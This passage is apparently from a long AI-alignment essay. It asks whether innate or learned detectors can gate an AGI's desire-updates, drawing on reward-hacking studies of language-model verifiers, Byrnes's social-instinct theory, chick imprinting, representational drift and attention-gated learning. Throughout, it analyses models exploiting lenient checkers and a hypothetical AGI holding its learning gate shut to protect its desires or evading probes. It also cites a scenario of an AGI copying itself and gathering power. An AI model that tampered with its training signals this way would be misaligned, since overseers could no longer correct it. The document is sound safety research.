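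*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) needs no reference judge because it uses tasks where a program can calculate the exact reward. The study degrades the checker in seven ways, each affecting one stage of the calculation. One degraded checker accepted answers too easily and ranked them the wrong way round in about 21% of selections. In every replication, training on this checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one, and most of the differences were statistically significant. A second checker that accepted answers too easily did more damage.

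A more accurate judge can also be harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a cheap judge, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, with an expensive one that agreed 92% of the time. With the cheap judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the expensive judge, the two rose together. Of the items the expensive judge newly credited during training, 15% to 28% were still wrong, but that share did not increase. Combined with Huang and colleagues' result, this suggests that accuracy sometimes goes with tamper-resistance but is not a reliable sign of it.

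Learned judges are also not always more accurate than fixed checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checking errors. In one, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a fixed checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a learned judge rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A learned judge helps most where rules work badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compares a fixed checker with 13 learned judges, likewise finds that a strong judge matters most for answers that are hard to check.

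Models can exploit fixed checks too. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark on which one trained model earned credit on up to 74% of the hard tasks without finding the intended rule. In another study, for 28.5% of sampled software tasks, an attacker found a program that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Training had not altered these checks, but they had flaws that a model could exploit through its answers, just as a photograph can trigger a face detector.

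### Random errors and errors a model can learn to cause

The language-model studies also show why a checker's average error rate can be misleading. If errors strike at random, with a share f of wrong answers accepted and a share n of right answers rejected, the average reward is f for a wrong answer and 1 − n for a right one. Subtracting the group's mean removes everything the two have in common and leaves only the difference between them:

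J = 1 − n − f

J is the checker's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models learning from a checker that makes errors, and concludes that as long as J is above zero, the errors mainly change how fast the model learns, not what it learns. Gupta and Joshi report that a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% for a model with correct rewards. However, a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

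Errors that a model can learn to cause have different effects from random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added flaws to an exact checker and used it to train models on arithmetic. Random errors and predictable rejections of right answers delayed learning, but the models ended up about as good as those trained with the exact checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from and stopped improving.

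In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 86% under the exact checker. The results differed because the model still did the arithmetic correctly when it used the first word, but tended to use the second in a style of answer that gave wrong results.

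The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse. Another accepted wrong answers on both sides, and so made more mistakes, but it only stopped the model from improving.

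Harmful errors can also be hard to find in a run that looks healthy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used existing software tests that were too lenient. The overall harm stayed within a limit the researchers had set in advance, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an engineer could have identified beforehand. Harmful errors could be similarly hard to find in a gate whose average error rate is 3.6%.

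A checker can also get worse as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) keeps an imperfect checker fixed and finds that a language model's reward can rise while its correctness falls. A correction based on audits reversed this, so exploitation is not always permanent, but the correction needs better information than the checker provides.

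### Where the parallel fails

These rates are weak evidence of how often an AGI would tamper with a learning gate. A language model gets a reward whenever it misleads its judge, but shutting a gate brings no reward in itself. Unless a learner has a desire it wants to protect, or a bias like the one that makes an action seem to succeed five times in six, it may leave even a badly flawed gate alone. But an AGI that understood its gate might find a flaw without hundreds of training steps.

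Random errors are probably worse for a gate than for a reward. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the reward that wrong answers get by chance, but a gate has no similar correction. In the worked example, the innate gate is wrongly open in 8% of moments, and each time it lets through the full unwanted update. These errors could therefore do more than slow learning down, even though the gate's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is a respectable 0.60.

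The comparison also makes fixed checks look too accurate. The mathematics checkers achieve 99% precision because they have the right answers to compare against. Nobody can give an innate detector the right answer about whether learning should be on at a particular moment, so its false-alarm rate is likely to be much higher.

The most important difference is that a learned judge sits outside the model. It reads the model's answers, and training the model doesn't change the judge's connections. This makes it more like the frozen image classifier described earlier than like a gate that reads the learner's thoughts. The studies therefore show how learners exploit a detector through the answers it is given, but not what happens when training changes the internal representations that a detector reads. Rewarding a model based on its own internal features would test that more closely.

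## Using an innate signal to train a learned detector

The strongest candidate for escaping the dilemma uses a crude innate signal only to control when a learned detector can change. The detector takes the learner's concepts as input, and the rest of the system uses its output continuously, even when the innate signal is absent. The learner therefore has little internal influence over when the detector learns, but the detector can respond to things that no innate circuit could detect.

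The detector's output is p = σ(u · z), the same formula as for the simplest learned gate, and its weights change by

Δu = η × D × (s − p) × z

Here s is the innate signal that the detector learns to predict, and D is the innate gate. When D = 0, the weights u don't change, but p still responds to whatever the learner is thinking. Engineers could feed p into the reward, as Byrnes thinks the brain does for compassion, or use it to gate desire-updates.

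### Byrnes's detector of other people

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts with innate circuits that respond to human faces, voices, touch and gait. Byrnes proposes that they all activate a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He is confident that the circuits exist, because nearly all animals have innate behaviours, such as mating and parenting, that they direct at conspecifics. He guesses that the flag is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

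Next, a short-term predictor learns which of the person's thoughts accompany the flag. Its output can also switch on the flag, so after enough learning, just thinking about a friend switches it on. The learning rate is zero when nobody is present, so the friend's absence does not weaken this response.

A predictor learns from whatever the person is thinking while the gate is open, so good timing is not enough, as with the spider that ran past during a daydream about Taylor Swift. Byrnes's solution relies on a difference between imagining and seeing. People can picture a dress while looking at a swamp because some visual areas of the cortex can work independently of the eyes. But when attention turns to vision, the activity in those areas has to fit what the eyes are receiving. The brainstem can therefore force a thought to be about what is in view by directing attention to vision, even though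 it cannot read the thought.

Innate circuits thus have some control over z as well as D. A learner that tried to think about something else whenever an update was due would have to overcome a reflex.

Attention can also give two predictors different meanings when both learn from the same signal. Byrnes gives the example of a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor of stress reads what a person sees, learns only while they attend to their eyes, and learns to predict stress when Zoe walks in. A second reads the person's representations of bodily feelings, learns only while they attend to their own body, and picks up the almost trivial rule that feeling stressed goes with being stressed. When the flag comes on, it briefly cuts attention to the person's own body, so any feelings still represented in the cortex are those associated with Zoe. The second predictor then indicates whether Zoe seems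 stressed. Byrnes is less sure of this step than of the innate detectors, and he presents the whole account as a sketch.

His shorter summary in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* omits that the detector must also learn at some moments when nobody is present. If the weights change only when a person is there, s is always 1 during learning and every update raises p, so the detector could eliminate its errors by responding to everything. The examples in his longer account suggest how it could learn at other moments, since they tie the learning rate to attention rather than to a person's presence. Looking attentively at an empty chair could teach the detector not to respond to chairs. But someone reading a friend's letter is also paying attention with no face in view, and an update at that moment would weaken their response to the friend. An engineer would have to decide which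 moments without people count as evidence, and a crude innate signal cannot distinguish looking at a chair from reading a letter.

### Why the detector responds to absent people

Byrnes illustrates the result with a thought experiment in which Omega, an omnipotent being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for any contact with Earth, and in return 100,000 people would never catch HIV. Byrnes would press it, but the offers get worse each day. By day ten, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

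The AGI that breaks rules unnoticed during training faces a similar series of offers, but it incurs no penalty for a breach that nobody notices. Byrnes finds it unpleasant to think about the aliens' suffering, so pressing the button is unpleasant for him even if nobody is watching.

He has never met these aliens, and if they had no faces and communicated by gurgling, his innate detectors would not respond to them anyway. In his account, the learned detector responds because the thought of a suffering alien is similar to the thought of a suffering person. It learned to recognise such thoughts around people, and nothing has since trained it to stop.

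Suppose the detector responds to the thought of an absent friend with strength 0.8, and each such thought counts as a mistake that moves the response a tenth of the way to zero. After 20 thoughts, the response is down to about 0.10. If the learning rate is zero, the response stays at 0.8.

A commenter on the post objected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that fear of punishment and dependence on others do more than compassion to stop people from behaving badly. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such a motive is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

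The detector's position in the system also matters. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes compares generalising before the reward with generalising after it. Suppose an innate circuit gives a negative reward for a big spider in view, and only the value function generalises from that to spiders out of sight. When the person closes their eyes, the negative reward stops, and the value function learns that closing one's eyes stops it. If a learned detector helps produce the reward instead, the thought of a nearby spider remains unpleasant, and the value function keeps treating the spider as bad.

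### Would empathy last without a gate?

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy needs no special mechanism. In his account, a brain cannot experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model that generalises from the rewards it has experienced. The world-model probably represents "eating chocolate" in much the same way whoever is eating, so a reward model that has learned to value one's own eating will also give some value to another person's. To avoid this, the brain would have to store every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, and would need at least twice as much data to learn them.

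Millidge's theory predicts that empathy should be stronger towards more similar creatures and widespread among mammals. He cites studies in which people empathise more with species closer to their own, and in which rats refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. These findings fit his theory, but would also fit an instinct that evolved because it helped animals cooperate.

Byrnes replied in the comments that a person who expects pleasure on seeing someone else eat chocolate doesn't get any, so the brain should correct the prediction. His *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) develops the point by comparing tofu with feta. They look similar and both go on a fork, but adults who like one don't automatically like the other. A brain that can tell the two apart well enough to predict how they taste can also value them differently, and telling "me eating tofu" from "Ahmed eating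 tofu" is at least as easy as telling tofu from feta. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but he expects this to last less than five minutes unless some evolved mechanism blocks the correction.

A small calculation shows the effect of such a mechanism. Suppose a meal's value is a + b if I eat it and a if Ahmed does, where a belongs to the general idea of eating and b to the idea that the eater is me. My own meals bring a reward of 1, and Ahmed's bring me none. If a brain starts from zero and learns only from my meals, a and b both rise to 0.5, so Ahmed's meals are worth 0.5 to me. If it then learns from Ahmed's meals too, with our meals alternating and each error changing the relevant values by a tenth of its size, a falls to about 0.05 after 50 rounds while b approaches 1. A gate that blocked learning from Ahmed's meals would have kept a at 0.5.

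Millidge answered that some empathy fades, since people grow used to sights that once moved them. He suggests that where empathy lasts, the brain turns the spillover into real reward, perhaps after another region checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He thinks he might stop if he saw it every day, but mostly because he would learn to direct his attention elsewhere.

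Both accounts expect some spillover at first, and both add a mechanism to explain why adults still have empathy. They disagree about how long spillover would last by itself and how much evolution had to add. If Byrnes is right, an AGI that constantly updated its desires would soon lose any accidentally acquired concern for people, which is a strong reason to gate the updates.

Another reader suggested that empathy could last without any extra circuit, because being nice to people is beneficial in almost every environment. Byrnes objected that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. For example, he avoided driving while he was under age, then started without a second thought. Even if the reader is right about humans, this wouldn't protect us well from an AGI, because it would be kind only as long as kindness benefited it.

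### Imprinting and permanent freezing

Filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns whom to follow, may be a simpler version of the same design. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes sketches how it could work in goslings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple visual circuit in the midbrain looks for anything roughly like a mother and, when it finds a match, trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. After that, the error signal is permanently zero. Innate circuits then reward the gosling for staying near anything the predictor recognises.

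The predictor can learn what one particular goose looks like, which no genome could specify. But the visual circuit is not very selective, and goslings without a mother have imprinted on boots and boxes. Once the learning window has closed, later experience cannot correct the mistake. Byrnes considers the sketch plausible but says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

Experiments on domestic chicks suggest that the real gate is more complicated than a three-hour timer. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the imprinting window cannot open until the chick's senses, motivation and movement have developed far enough. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* gives the window as roughly the first three days, and reports that the thyroid hormone T3 flows into the brain during imprinting. Chicks do not imprint if researchers block this inflow.

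When the window closes depends partly on what the chick has experienced. According to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, imprinting is self-terminating and usually happens within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, but the window stays open for a few more days if the chick finds nothing suitable. An injection of the thyroid hormone T3 can also reopen it. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks aged four to six days, which normally cannot imprint, can do so about 30 minutes after the injection. However, McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, notes that extra thyroid hormone cannot extend the window beyond about ten days after hatching.

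McCabe's review also suggests that a detector should not stop learning too early. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up box or cylinder gave chicks a preference that lasted at least two days. Seeing a different object the next day weakened that preference, but less so if the initial training had been longer. Early in imprinting, chicks also go through a phase of preferring objects slightly different from the familiar one, which may help them learn what their mother looks like from different angles and in different light.

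Imprinting on a poor first object may do less damage than the boots and boxes suggest. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) trained chicks on a rotating red toy. Such training also brings out an innate preference for things that move like animals, which the researchers tested with an animation of a walking chick made from points of light. This preference could draw a chick towards real hens even if it first imprinted on a toy. An engineer could similarly give an AGI a second innate signal to catch some of the first one's mistakes.

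### A program that learned to recognise hands

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a working program in which a crude signal trains a much better detector. The researchers wanted to explain how babies learn to recognise hands, which are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out in a scene. They gave the program 30 videos, about 65 minutes in all, of people moving around and handling objects, with no hands labelled.

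The researchers call the built-in signal a mover event. The program divided each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and looked for motion that entered a cell, stayed briefly and left it looking different, as when a hand picks up a cup. This did not require recognising any object. About 65% of the image regions it picked out contained hands. Three more general methods, which looked for eye-catching regions, likely objects or features typical of people, each found hands less than 2% of the time.

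The program then trained a standard classifier on the regions from mover events. At first, 97% of its detections were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something. To find more, it followed each detected hand for up to two seconds and collected images of it in other positions. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the face and arms. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on hand-labelled data.

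The program also used mover events to learn to estimate where people were looking, since people usually look at an object as they reach for it. Its estimates for people it had not seen before were nearly as accurate as those of human observers. However, the program started with more than a motion detector, because it used existing software to find faces.

The experiment is good evidence that a simple signal can teach a concept that the signal could not define. But the innate signal alone produced a very narrow detector, and most of the improvement came after the first stage, when the program used its own detections as new training examples. In an AGI, letting the detector choose its own examples would make it more informative, but would also let the learner's representations influence when it learns. The experiment did not test tamper-resistance, because the people in the videos were unaffected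 by what the program learned and the program had no desires to protect.

What the detector learns also depends on what triggers the signal. Ullman and colleagues predict that babies who often saw a mechanical device moving objects would come to expect it to behave like a hand.

### The learner still shapes what the detector reads

An innate gate protects the detector's weights u, but the learner still produces the representation z. The learner can therefore change the detector's output by changing how it thinks, even if u stays fixed.

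Byrnes describes how people do this in *Social drives 1*. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, the easiest relief is to think about something else. People can also come to see the friend as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or doing fine. Each of these reduces the discomfort, so reward reinforces it. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, and that anxiety can force their attention back.

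This motive is stronger than the motive to tamper with an ordinary gate, because here the detector's output directly affects the reward. If the learner finds a way of thinking about absent people that doesn't set off the detector, the innate gate also keeps the detector from being corrected while those people are away. The gate can therefore preserve mistakes as well as compassion, as with the lasting fear of harmless spiders.

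Engineers could connect the detector to a frozen copy of the learner, so that further training cannot change the features the detector reads. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact, in the language model Gemma 3 12B. A stronger model with web search first checked Gemma's claims and Gemma's attempts to correct or retract them. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict these verdicts from the original Gemma's activity. This resembles Byrnes's arrangement in that an outside check trains a detector, which then works without the check.

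During reinforcement learning, one copy of Gemma was trained to correct or retract doubtful claims. The frozen copy processed the results, and its probes supplied the main part of the reward. After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and 13 came from the corrections. The other 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of this last effect did not depend on the training, since the untrained model got about 25 points from inserted corrections, according to an account of *Features as Rewards* by Goodfire, the researchers' employer.

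Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, and the researchers estimate that using the stronger model would have cost about $344,000. The trained model did not appear to have learned to evade the probes. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, the choices were about equally good whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. This comparison comes from a single training run, and the researchers say that more optimisation might change the result. They also used the stronger model both to label the training data and to grade the outcome, though they checked samples by hand.

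A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, raises much the same objection that Yudkowsky made to training against a detector of bad thoughts. The frozen copy removes the most direct way to fool the probes, because the training software cannot improve the score by changing the features that the probes read. The trained model can raise its score only through what it writes, but that is also all the probes judge. A frozen copy that read an AGI's messages would miss a plan that the AGI kept to itself. Engineers could feed the AGI's internal activity to the probes instead, but then the AGI's own training could again change what they read.

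Internal features can also be associated with success and still be a bad basis for choosing actions. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) studied a robot-control model whose internal features tracked the stages of a task and were associated with success. Choosing the actions that scored highest on these features raised the internal reward far above that of random choices, but did not improve the robot's success. The researchers did no further training, so the model had not learned to cheat.

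### Features that drift

A frozen detector can also fail when the learner has no motive to make it fail, because the features it reads may change their meaning. In animals, the neurons that respond to a particular place or picture change over days and weeks, even if the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes an influential study of mice that had already mastered a maze. A decoder, a program that reads information from neural activity, did worse on recordings made further from the day it had been trained on.

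*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) measured how fast this happens in four regions of the cortex. The correlation between activity patterns in neighbouring sessions averaged 0.40 to 0.50, depending on the region. Similarity declined in all four regions with a time constant of nine to ten sessions. If it kept falling towards zero at that rate, about a third of the original similarity would remain after ten sessions and an eighth after twenty.

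Setting every learning rate to zero might not prevent representational drift, in which neurons change what they respond to. In the network model of *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025), drift came from random shifts in how easily neurons fired, while their connections stayed the same. Some of the drift that researchers measure may also come from animals looking at the same picture differently on different days.

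A detector can keep up with drift if it continues to learn. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (2026) compares a fixed decoder with one that adjusts itself using only regularities in the neural activity. The adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after the fixed one had fallen to chance. It did best when a few large changes accounted for much of the drift. Otherwise it needed more neurons or slower drift. The researchers present the adaptive decoder as a best case and don't claim that brains work this way.

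Drift is therefore a serious problem for a detector that freezes permanently, as in Byrnes's imprinting sketch, and a smaller one for his detector of other people, which can readjust whenever somebody is around. Most humans meet other people every day, but an AGI that worked alone for months would have no chance to readjust. An adaptive decoder could readjust without people present, but because it would adapt to any change in the learner's activity, it could not distinguish harmless drift from a gradual change in whom the learner regards as a person.

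A frozen copy of an artificial network does not drift, but it also does not learn, so an AGI that kept discovering things would eventually have thoughts that the copy had not been trained on.

### New cases and the moral circle

Even if the features kept their meaning, new situations could stretch the concept that the detector had learned. This problem, which Byrnes calls concept extrapolation, is the main danger of under-sculpting. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines an AGI that wants to be corrigible, or open to human correction, and is considering whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by corrigibility and conflict with the rest. The AGI might settle on a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or form new concepts with no value attached and be indifferent.

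Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because words like "flourishing" partly just mean "good". The concept will therefore always seem to extrapolate well to anyone who judges new cases by their own feelings. One possible solution is to give an AGI desires so precise that no new situation could make them ambiguous. But he knows of no concept that would stay precise in any future the AGI could create, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and also help protect society from other AGIs.

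Today's language models seem to be a counterexample, since they give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction scenarios. Byrnes responds that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such scenarios are not really new to the models. A commenter argues that an AGI might well think through new cases as people do, using moral intuitions it picked up in training. Byrnes concedes that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument wrongly.

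A detector of people has difficulty with minds that lack human faces or voices. No innate signal will ever identify them as people, so the detector has to rely on how closely they resemble the people it learned from. This can extend concern too widely. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, a chatbot that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. A humanoid robot would cause a different problem, because its face could set off the innate signal and train the detector to treat it as a person whether or not it had any feelings.

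The circle can also be too narrow. The same commenter argued that much of the morality that matters for alignment comes from culture rather than from innate social instincts. For most of history, people who lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer rarely objected to slavery, and few people today object to eating meat. Philosophical reasoning later extended compassion to strangers and animals, and with enough exposure some people came to feel these ideas viscerally. The commenter would rather be ruled by a being with the morals of the AI model Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

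Slavery is a difficult case for Byrnes's design because the victims were physically present, with human faces and voices. The innate signal should have been on, and the detector had ample opportunity to learn. Byrnes replied that indifference is the default for any learner, so compassion is what needs explaining. He also thinks that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to, and that even the most abstract moral movements draw on innate feelings.

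Both could be right, since an innate signal may supply the capacity for compassion while culture determines much of whom it extends to. But culture often arrives through books and other media, when no person is in view and the gate is shut. Reading a former slave's autobiography may change how someone thinks of slaves, and therefore the detector's input, without changing the detector itself. Propaganda that depicts a group as vermin can work the same way, and an innate gate cannot distinguish it from the autobiography.

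## Limiting the learner's influence on a mixed gate

An engineer could also let innate and learned signals jointly control the gate. The gate might open only when an innate face detector and a learned detector of informed supervisors both respond, or it might open when either one does. Such a gate would use some of what the learner has learned, while the innate signal would limit the learner's influence over it.

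### Requiring both signals or accepting either

In the worked example, learning should be on in 20% of moments. The innate detector has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the learned detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose the two detectors err independently.

An AND gate, which requires both signals, opens in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of the moments when it should, and in only 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the moments when it shouldn't. Its error rate is

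0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.002 ≈ 6.9%

An OR gate opens when either detector signals. It misses only 1.5% of the moments when it should open, because both detectors have to miss them, but false alarms from either detector open it in 11.8% of the moments when it should be shut. Its overall error rate is about 9.7%.

Both gates are less accurate than the learned detector alone, but each limits the damage from one kind of tampering. The table gives the error rates when the learner does not tamper with its own signal and when it holds the signal permanently on or off.

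| Gate | No tampering | Signal held on | Signal held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate detector alone | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Learned detector alone | 2.6% | 80% | 20% |
| AND | 6.9% | 14% | 20% |
| OR | 9.7% | 80% | 14% |

If the learner holds its signal on, an AND gate depends only on the innate detector, which is a modest loss. If the learner holds its signal off, the AND gate never opens. An OR gate depends only on the innate detector when the learner's signal is held off, and it never closes when the signal is held on.

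These averages can be misleading. They were in the example where the learner shut the gate only at the 1% of moments when an update threatened its desires. Against that learner, the AND gate has an error rate of 7.5% and the OR gate 10.0%, but the AND gate never opens at those critical moments, while the OR gate opens at 70% of them. The OR gate is the better choice if missing an update at a critical moment is more than about 4.6 times as harmful as an ordinary error. It is also better than the innate detector alone, because it opens equally often at the critical moments and makes fewer mistakes the rest of the time.

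Real detectors would probably not err independently, but this matters little here. If the learned detector erred only when the innate one did, the error rates without tampering would be 7.6% for AND and 9.0% for OR. The figures for a signal held permanently on or off would not change.

However, these limits apply only to what the learner can do by thinking. A learner would keep an OR gate shut if it held its own signal off and stayed away from people, and it could open an AND gate if it held its signal on in front of a photograph of a person. Both methods require visible behaviour as well as a change in thought.

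### Stuck open or stuck shut

Each combination limits tampering in only one direction, so the designer has to decide whether a gate stuck open or stuck shut would be worse.

A gate stuck open leads to over-sculpting. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects that an AGI rewarded for breaking rules unnoticed would eventually copy itself across the internet and gather resources and power. People can partly predict this kind of failure by examining the reward function and asking which strategies would score highly. A gate stuck shut leads to under-sculpting, whose results are harder to predict. Byrnes describes the choice between the two errors as "pick your poison" and doesn't recommend either over the other.

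The choice between AND and OR depends largely on whether the engineers trust the reward function more than the AGI's present desires. Early in training the desires are barely formed, so freezing them would be worse than letting a flawed reward shape them a little longer. If the AGI later seems to want roughly the right things and the reward has known loopholes, a gate stuck open is the greater danger, which favours AND. But an AGI with bad desires that it wants to keep has a reason to hold the gate shut, and an AND gate lets it do so. So engineers who can't tell good desires from well-hidden bad ones have reason to prefer OR, even though it lets through more unwanted updates.

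Designers could also try to get both kinds of protection by using an AND gate for updates that strengthen a desire and an OR gate for updates that weaken one. A learner that held its signal off would then gain little, because nothing could strengthen its desires, while the innate detector would still let through updates that weaken them. But this design would make the AGI pessimistic. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, so its true value is 0.5. If learning should always be on, upward updates pass 66.5% of the time and downward ones 98.5%, and the AGI's estimate settles at 0.665/(0.665 + 0.985) ≈ 0.40. The direction of an update is also a poor guide to whether it is a correction. If a supervisor reacts badly to an honest report, the update weakens the AGI's desire to be honest, and the OR gate would usually let it through.

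### Attention-gated learning

Models of how brains learn contain something like an AND gate. A reward signal broadcast across a network doesn't indicate which connections contributed to a success. In *Attention-gated reinforcement learning of internal representations for classification*, Roelfsema and Van Ooyen (2005) proposed that the output unit for the chosen response also sends a feedback signal to earlier layers, and that connections change only where the two signals coincide. In classification tasks, networks trained this way learned as efficiently as networks given the right answers.

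Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2015), in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, extended the scheme to tasks that require memory. Their rule for an input connection is

Δv = β × δ × tag

Here β is the learning rate and δ is the broadcast reward prediction error. The tag is an eligibility trace. Each action adds to it the product of the input, the receiving unit's sensitivity to a change in its input, and the strength of the feedback from the chosen action. With an input of 1, a sensitivity of 0.25 and a feedback strength of 0.8, a new tag is 0.2. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the connection grows by 0.01. If the unit gets no feedback from the chosen action, the new tag is zero and the connection does not change, however large δ is.

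All 100 simulated networks using this rule, each with only seven units in its middle layer, learned to report which of two successive vibrations was faster, in a median of 3,036 trials. When the first vibration was always the same, the networks learned to ignore it and judged the second against a fixed standard, as monkeys do. *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018) later applied the idea to deeper networks, and *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) applied it to brain-machine interfaces that keep adapting.

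Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, tested how attention gates learning in 16 people. Each trial showed two icons on the left and two on the right. Participants attended to one side and learned by trial and error which button went with an icon there. An icon on the other side indicated the correct button equally well and was followed by the same feedback and points. Afterwards, people chose the correct button 96% of the time for the attended icons and 48.4% of the time for the unattended ones, no better than guessing.

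Reward had subtler effects. People learned icons worth ten points no faster than icons worth nothing, perhaps because being right was rewarding enough. In a later task, they were quicker to find icons that had earned points. This effect was stronger for attended icons but also appeared for unattended ones, so inattention did not block all learning.

*Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates* (Arsenault and Vanduffel, 2019) provides stronger evidence against a strict AND gate. Two macaques performed a difficult colour task while faint patterns of moving dots appeared elsewhere on the screen. Whenever the dots drifted in one direction on one side, the researchers electrically stimulated the ventral tegmental area, the dopamine region from the brain-scanner studies. The monkeys became better at judging motion on that side than on the other.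 Their performance on the colour task was the same whichever pattern appeared, which suggests that the paired dots had not drawn their attention. A strong enough neuromodulator signal can apparently cause learning without attention, though artificial stimulation may be stronger than anything the brain produces itself.

As a template for a safe gate, attention-gated learning has two weaknesses. The broadcast signal is not innate. In Rombouts and colleagues' model it is

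δ = r + γq′ − q

where r is the reward, q is the value the network predicted for its last action, q′ is the value it predicts for its next one, and γ discounts the future. With r = 0, γ = 0.9, q′ = 1 and q = 0.6, δ is 0.3, so the network learns from its own prediction without receiving any reward. Both of the signals that the rule multiplies therefore depend on the learner.

The other weakness is that the feedback follows the learner's choice, right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks* cites recordings from monkeys tracing curves, in which the curve a monkey selected produced stronger activity in its visual cortex even when the selection was wrong. A learner that can influence this feedback may not be able to stop learning altogether, but it can influence which of its connections change. An AGI that thought about a faulty sensor each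 time it was penalized might update its opinion of the sensor and leave the desire that led to the penalty unchanged.

### A crude signal followed by a better one

A gate could also use the two signals in sequence. The innate signal would open the gate, and the learned signal would confirm or cancel the opening a moment later. The dopamine response has a crude early phase and a more informative later one, which suggests how this could work. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, argues that the early phase detects anything that might be a reward and the later phase represents its value to the animal.

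The two phases are easiest to tell apart when a stimulus takes time to recognise. In one experiment that Schultz reviews, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Dopamine neurons first gave a brief burst that was the same for every display, then a second response that was larger when the motion was clearer and the monkey was more likely to earn a reward. In another experiment, signals predicted the same amount of juice after 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. The first response hardly varied, while the second shrank as the delay grew, as did the monkeys' preference. Arsenault and Vanduffel recorded the same sequence in one of their monkeys. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the neurons responded equally to pictures that predicted juice with five different probabilities. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, their responses to all five differed.

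Schultz thinks this arrangement combines speed with accuracy. The crude early burst lets the animal prepare to act, and the accurate later signal arrives in time to cancel the action if the object is worthless. The later signal also lasts until the reward comes, whereas the early burst ends in a fraction of a second.

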